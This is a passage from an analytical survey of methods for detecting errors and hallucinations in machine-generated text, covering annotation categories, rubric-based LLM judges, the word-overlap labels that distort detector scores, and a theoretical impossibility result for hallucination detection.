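The difference between soft and hard F1 helps to identify vague categories. For o3-mini on texts generated from data, F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.33 when the categories had to match. For Gemini on propaganda, which has 18 categories, it fell from 0.34 to 0.14. But a careless annotator could produce the same drop. A better test would be to rewrite the definitions and have both people and models annotate the texts again. If agreement improved in both groups, the old definitions were at least part of the cause. The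 trial without guidelines did only half of this, because it changed the instructions only for the models.

Sometimes the guidelines do not cover a feature of the material. *FACET*, an entry in the 2026 round of the WMT competition, used GPT-4.1-mini to annotate translations of speech transcripts. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that in trial runs the model flagged "um" and "uh" as errors, but the developers regarded them as a normal feature of transcripts. An annotator with no instructions about hesitations could reasonably have decided either way.

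### Choosing the categories for each text

A longer list of categories leads a model to look for more kinds of error, including some that the text does not contain. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Chinese–English translations with Qwen3-8B and then tried to choose a suitable list for each translation.

| Categories in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
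|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed list | 18.2% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| Short list | 14.8% | 65.6% | 24.2% |
| Full list | 10.9% | 76.5% | 19.1% |
| List chosen for each translation | 22.3% | 69.8% | 33.8% |

In one example, the source refers to the cultural backgrounds of China and the West, but the translation has "the cultural context of the Midwest" and also gets the end of the sentence wrong. Without a detailed list, the model marked a small part of the faulty text and no correct text. With the full list, it marked all the faulty text, but more than two thirds of what it marked was correct. A medium-length list gave the best result.

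The method makes its choices in stages:

1. A small trained classifier selects up to three of seven broad categories, such as accuracy or style.
2. Another classifier estimates whether the translation is free of errors. If so, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the model looks for errors with a short list of subtypes from the selected categories.
4. A further classifier decides, partly from that first result, whether to repeat the search with a longer list.

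Training the classifier seems to be essential. With no detailed list of categories, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 27.2% for Chinese–English and 21.1% for English–German. When it chose its own categories without a trained classifier, it scored 29.9% and 20.9%. With the trained classifier, it scored 33.8% and 32.9%.

Xu and colleagues trained the classifiers on annotations from the same competition that supplied the test. The classifiers may therefore have learned what those annotators tended to mark, as well as which errors a translation is likely to contain. The team has not yet tested the classifiers on translations annotated under different rules, which would show how much of the improvement carries over.

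### People correcting a model's annotations

A person can also start from a program's annotations and correct them, as in the best entry to the basketball competition. Almaghout and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025 that tried this on translations. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan found that annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with automatic suggestions and 0.5 without. Leaving out segments that the program considered error-free reduced the annotation budget by 24%. Riley and colleagues had people revise automatic MQM annotations. The revised annotations marked errors that people had missed when working from scratch, and revising took up to 12% less time.

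These savings are small compared with the difference between $3.60 and $500, because a person still reads most of the text. The main benefit is that people find more errors. But annotators may accept bad suggestions, so three times as many marks may not mean three times as many real errors. In the check by Kasner and colleagues, 26 of the 108 model annotations on texts generated from data were incorrect.

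Zouhar and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more with each other when they had suggestions. This is weak evidence of better work, because two people who start from the same suggestions will agree more even if neither checks them carefully. A researcher could measure this effect by adding false suggestions and counting how many the annotators remove.

Leaving out supposedly error-free segments carries a different risk, because annotators will miss any errors in them. The error-free classifier built by Xu and colleagues would have spared annotators 386 of 1,664 Chinese–English translations, but those included 36 of the 555 translations that contained errors.

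## Why many acceptable outputs limit automation

Several detectors described so far failed on correct texts that differed from the expected one. The pattern script for restaurant records made mistakes on human paraphrases, and dependency edge accuracy penalised good word orders. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' general reason for doubting automation was that many different outputs can be correct. They were partly right, since better detectors can handle varied wording but may have no standard to apply when the purpose of the text also varies.

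### Three facts and 384 texts

Suppose a description of the Quayside Museum must convey three facts in any order, and a writer can express each fact in four ways.

| Fact | Acceptable wordings |
|---|---|
| Year of opening | "The museum opened in 1987"; "The museum dates from 1987"; "The museum has been open since 1987"; "The museum's first year was 1987" |
| Price | "Entry is free"; "Admission costs nothing"; "There is no charge to enter"; "Visitors do not pay" |
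| Closing day | "It is closed on Mondays"; "It is shut on Mondays"; "It does not open on Mondays"; "Monday is its closing day" |

Three facts can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. If each fact has four acceptable wordings, each order allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, which makes 384 acceptable texts. Ten references cover at most 2.6% of them, so a detector that treats every difference from the references as an error would flag at least 374 correct texts. Collecting more references helps very little, because the number of acceptable texts grows so quickly with the number of facts. With five facts there are 5! × 4⁵ = 122,880 acceptable texts, and ten references cover at most 0.008% of them.

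Most reference-based measures give credit for partial overlap, but they can still rank a wrong text above a right one. ROUGE-L, a score from summarisation research, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. Its F1 is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference is "The museum opened in 1987. Entry is free. It is closed on Mondays."

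| Output | Correct? | Longest shared series | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed Mondays, the museum has welcomed visitors without charge since 1987." | Yes | 3 words ("the museum 1987") | 6/24 = 0.25 |
| "The museum opened in 1978. Entry is free. It is closed on Mondays." | No, wrong year | 12 words | 24/26 = 0.92 |

Three yes-or-no questions are enough, however, to check all 384 texts: does the text say that the museum opened in 1987, that entry is free, and that it is closed on Mondays? A program could answer them with the twelve patterns in the first table, and a language model could also recognise wordings that nobody had listed. A fourth question, whether the text states anything else, would catch an invented café. Going from three facts to five multiplies the number of acceptable texts by 320 but adds only two questions. A large number of acceptable texts is therefore no obstacle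 in itself, as long as they all have the same content and the program can answer the questions reliably.

### Detectors scored with word-overlap labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much differences in wording can distort evaluation even when the right answer is fixed. Researchers testing a hallucination detector on question answering need to know which test answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L for this, counting an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3 against the reference answer. That rule would label the correct museum text above a hallucination and accept the one with the wrong year.

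Three people checked 200 answers that a small Mistral model had given to questions from Google searches. ROUGE-L caught 95.7% of the answers they judged wrong, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged as hallucinated were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so these figures exaggerate ROUGE-L's lack of precision. On the full datasets, measured against GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, ROUGE-L's precision was 63% for Mistral and 73% for a Llama model.

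The team then rescored several detectors with the judge's labels. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. With Llama, the averages for both methods barely changed, so the faulty labels did not inflate every detector's score equally.

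Answer length explains part of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether they were right or wrong, so a detector could score well just by flagging long answers. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, without adding any content, raised the measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length is also a crude but real sign of error. With the judge's labels and example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

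These results support the reply about yes-or-no questions. The questions had definite answers, and a judge that compared meanings agreed with people much more often than a program that compared words.

### A story has no list of required facts

If the request is instead "Write a short story set in the Quayside Museum," the three questions are useless, because a good story may never mention the price or the closing day. The writer can legitimately invent a rooftop café. If the narrator says the museum opened in 1987 and later says 1897, the writer may have lost track, or the narrator may be lying. If a guide announces on every page that entry is free, the repetition may be a running joke.

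Acceptable texts can differ in wording, content and purpose. Descriptions that must convey a whole record differ only in wording, while summaries can also differ in what they include. Stories can differ in their intended effect on the reader as well, and that effect determines whether a contradiction is a fault.

| | Wording varies (description of a record) | Content varies too (summary) | Purpose varies too (story) |
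|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Checkable if the detector accepts alternative orders | Checkable in the same way | Mostly checkable, except in dialect or verse |
| Repetition | Checkable, since each fact should appear once | Mostly checkable | Loops are checkable, but refrains and jokes need interpretation |
| Omission | Checkable against the record | Checkable only with a rule about what matters | Checkable only for things the request demands |
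| Hallucination | Checkable against the record | Checkable against the source | Checkable only for facts that the story has to respect |

Choice of content mainly affects omissions, because a summary may leave things out but must not contradict its source.

What counts as an error depends largely on the text's purpose, but even a request for a story can set specific conditions, such as a limit of 500 words or a murder in the first paragraph. A historical novel may also have to respect real dates. A detector can check these requirements without assessing the story's quality.

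### How much human writers differ

*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan et al., 2023) measures how much people's texts differ when they respond to the same input. It distinguishes differences in communicative goal (both content and purpose) from differences in how people word the same goal. One person might answer "How is your day?" with "Fantastic, thank you!" and another with "I asked you first". Both replies are acceptable, and no list of required facts would fit both.

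The team took random pairs of human-written texts for each input and measured three distances between them: the share of words that did not match, the share of word-class pairs that did not match, and the difference in meaning, using a model that represents sentences as numbers.

| Task | Inputs | Human texts per input | Variation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 500 sentences | 10 additional translations | Low |
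| Simplifying sentences | 2,000 sentences | 10 | Low, but higher in syntax than for translation |
| Stories | 759 prompts | At least 5 | High in words and meaning, low in syntax |
| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations | 5 additional replies | Highest on all three measures |

Many pairs of dialogue replies had no words in common. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that even a few references cannot represent the acceptable outputs in open-ended tasks. Syntax varied little between stories, which suggests that a grammar check has a more stable target than a content check.

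The exact ranking of the tasks is less certain. In the dialogue data, each annotator wrote up to three replies to a conversation and could deliberately make them different. The stories came from an online forum where writers could read each other's work, which may have made the stories more alike. The distances also do not separate differences in goal from differences in wording.

### Error types in open-ended text

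*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of open-ended generation in which a blog post called "Recipes for success this Holiday season" could explain how to roast a turkey or how to cope with stress. Some errors in open-ended text are still plain to most readers, and the paper presents a scheme called Scarecrow for marking them.

Language models and journalists continued news articles from their first sentence, and ten crowdworkers marked errors in each continuation, producing more than 41,000 marked spans in about 1,300 paragraphs. The ten error categories include redundancy, self-contradiction, bad maths and departures from the prompt, but none covers missing content. This fits the argument above, since the first sentence of an article does not determine what the rest must contain.

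Dou and colleagues then trained a classifier on 1,063 of the texts and tested it on another 100. They compared the classifier's marks with the combined marks of all ten annotators, and each annotator's marks with those of the other nine combined.

| Category | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall | One person: precision | One person: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
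| Off-prompt | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Incoherent | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Bad maths | None correct | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Needs Google | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The classifier did best on the "needs Google" label, which marks a claim the reader would have to look up. Such a claim is not necessarily an error, and annotators used this label most often on text written by people. The classifier also found most of the redundancy, but with many false alarms.

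The model was small and trained on text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, so its results do not indicate what current models can do. The human results are more informative today. People's recall was low partly because nine annotators together mark many things that any one of them misses, but that cannot explain their low precision. About half of the words that one person marked as self-contradictory were not marked that way by any of the other nine, compared with 12% for redundancy. Readers evidently agree more about redundancy than about self-contradiction.

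### When readers prefer different answers

A developer can ask an LLM judge for an overall rating even when nobody can list the errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such ratings match people's. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from four LLM judges, six reward models (trained to predict human preferences) and 56 language models, whose score was the answer's perplexity.

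All three kinds of score tracked the average human judgment less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when all the answers are about equally good, small random differences make up more of the variation and any correlation will fall. The average can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a story 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, the average is 3, a score that no rater gave.

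If readers disagree about whether a strange ending ruins a story, a detector that marks the ending as incoherent is taking one side.

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that when one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. If systems write only a small part of what would be acceptable, a detector may need to handle only that part. The pattern script, for example, worked well on TGen's uniform sentences.

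Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how far the similarity scores support this conclusion. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. However, they too found strong concentration in one case, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. A detector that had learned to treat the river comparison as normal might handle most of these answers well and still misjudge the 22 that mentioned a glacier.

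### Questions written for each prompt

If an open-ended request comes without a rubric, which is a list of questions for checking the output, a person or a model can try to write one. A rubric for a walking tour for elderly visitors might include questions about whether the route is accessible and has places to rest, even though neither requirement is in the request.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request without seeing the answers. An LLM judge then had to choose the answer that people preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

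| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge | Rubric by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The accuracy without a rubric is low because the team selected difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The gap between the last two columns is more informative because they differ only in the source of the rubric. These judges could apply good questions fairly well but could not write them. The five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' questions, and more than half of each method's questions matched none of the experts'. Generating more rubrics for each request did not help.

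One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model-generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Careful checking afterwards could not correct this, because the generated rubric was wrong about what a good answer should do.

Other studies also found moderate agreement at best. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on generated rubrics correlated at 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human-written ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges applied identical criteria to research reports, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.57 depending on the importance of the criterion. Kappa was 0.65 on reports from the weakest system and 0.40 on those from the best, so the judges agreed least where the faults were presumably hardest to see.

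Human experts disagree as well. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Rubrics from a trained generator predicted the preferred report 65.7% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling, but a program could in principle predict the majority's choice more often than two experts agree with each other.

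Rubrics are least suited to creative writing. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, but a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no questions may not capture quality in creative work.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's shared taste written criteria can capture. One model predicted which stories received the most votes on a Reddit forum using only scores on written criteria, and reached an AUROC of 0.665. Another also read the stories and reached 0.792. Since 0.5 is chance, the criteria captured

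(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

of the predictable preference. For lists of the best stories chosen by editors, the criteria captured all of it. For code, mathematics, journalism and law, they captured at least 85%. Stories as such therefore do not defeat written criteria, and the way people select them matters too. The study is about popularity, however, and an unpopular story may contain no errors.

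People also apply some criteria more consistently than others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier studies. Experts had a kappa of 0.27 on whether a story was coherent and 0.39 on its plot structure, but above 0.7 when classifying unreliable narrators. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but they suggest that readers can recognise a literary device more consistently than they can judge whether a plot holds together.

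### Rubric scores that look better than they are

A high rubric score may mean only that the questions were easy. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), writing by AI agents averaged 98.3% on rubrics written by language models alone, and those rubrics failed to distinguish poor work from good. Similarly, experts in *R2-Write* (2026) accepted 91.3% of a judge's evaluations of reports, but they were reviewing verdicts the judge had already given instead of scoring the reports independently.

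Agreement between judges can also mislead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but did not increase their agreement with people. The procedure included replacing criteria with simple programs where possible, but none of the 75 criteria could be replaced.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a classifier could partly predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric, without the text being evaluated. That could be harmless if some criteria are harder to meet than others. But the judges also often kept the same verdict when the team reversed the criterion or the answer, which suggests that they were not always checking the text against the question.

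### A theoretical limit on detecting hallucinations

A separate line of work asks whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat this as a game with the following parts:

- *X* is the set of all possible statements.
- *L*₁, *L*₂, … are possible worlds. Each is the set of statements that would be true in that world.
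- *K* is the actual world. It is one of the *L*s, but the detector does not know which.
- *G* is the set of statements that the system can produce. The system hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*.

At each step, the detector receives one true statement from *K*. It can check whether particular statements belong to *G* or to any of the possible worlds, and then it must output whether the system hallucinates. An opponent chooses the order of the true statements and may repeat them, but every one must eventually appear. The detector succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on, and it does not have to identify that point.

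Suppose the statements are "the museum is open on day 1", "the museum is open on day 2" and so on. The museum either stays open forever or closes for good after some unknown day. The system generates all of these statements, so it hallucinates only if the museum closes.

The opponent begins by repeating the statement about day 1. The museum may have closed after that day, so a successful detector must eventually answer that the system hallucinates. The opponent then reveals day 2 and repeats the statement about that day until the detector gives the same answer again, then reveals day 3, and so on. If the museum never closes, the detector raises false alarms forever. No detector can succeed in every possible world, because one that stops raising these alarms will miss the hallucinations if the museum does close.

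Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with only true examples, a detector exists for a collection of worlds if and only if some procedure can eventually identify the actual world from such examples. If such a procedure exists, a detector can use it to find the actual world and check the system's statements against it. Conversely, if a detector exists, it can be used to build the procedure. The procedure discards any world that lacks one of the true statements seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a system's output, which eventually identifies the worlds that contain extra, false statements. The first world on the list to pass both tests is eventually the actual one.

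Earlier work in learning theory had shown that identification is impossible for most collections. The paper wrongly presents its own illustration as one of these. In it, each world consists of the multiples of some number. The greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far eventually equals that number, so a detector does exist. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every collection of worlds, however many true statements they contain. If every possible statement eventually appears with a label of true or false, the detector only has to check whether the system can produce any statement labelled false. In the museum example, a false label on "the museum is open on day 501" would expose the error in any system that can produce that statement.

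Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training detectors on labelled errors. The result is consistent with the practical value of collections such as RAGTruth, but the proof does not show how many labels a real detector needs. The method may report no hallucinations for a very long time before the decisive label appears. The paper also assumes that the labels are correct and leaves open what happens when some are wrong.

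The negative result also has limits. Real detectors often have help that the game excludes, such as a source document or a search engine, although Karbasi and colleagues argue that a task that is impossible in their simplified setting is likely to be even harder in practice. A detector can also be useful without working in every possible case. An editor checking whether one museum description matches its record does not need a detector that can judge everything the system could write.

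The game also requires every statement to be either true or false, with no prompt for context. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some real statements do not fit this division. A story's description of a rooftop café is one example, because the label "false" would be correct for a guidebook but irrelevant to the story.
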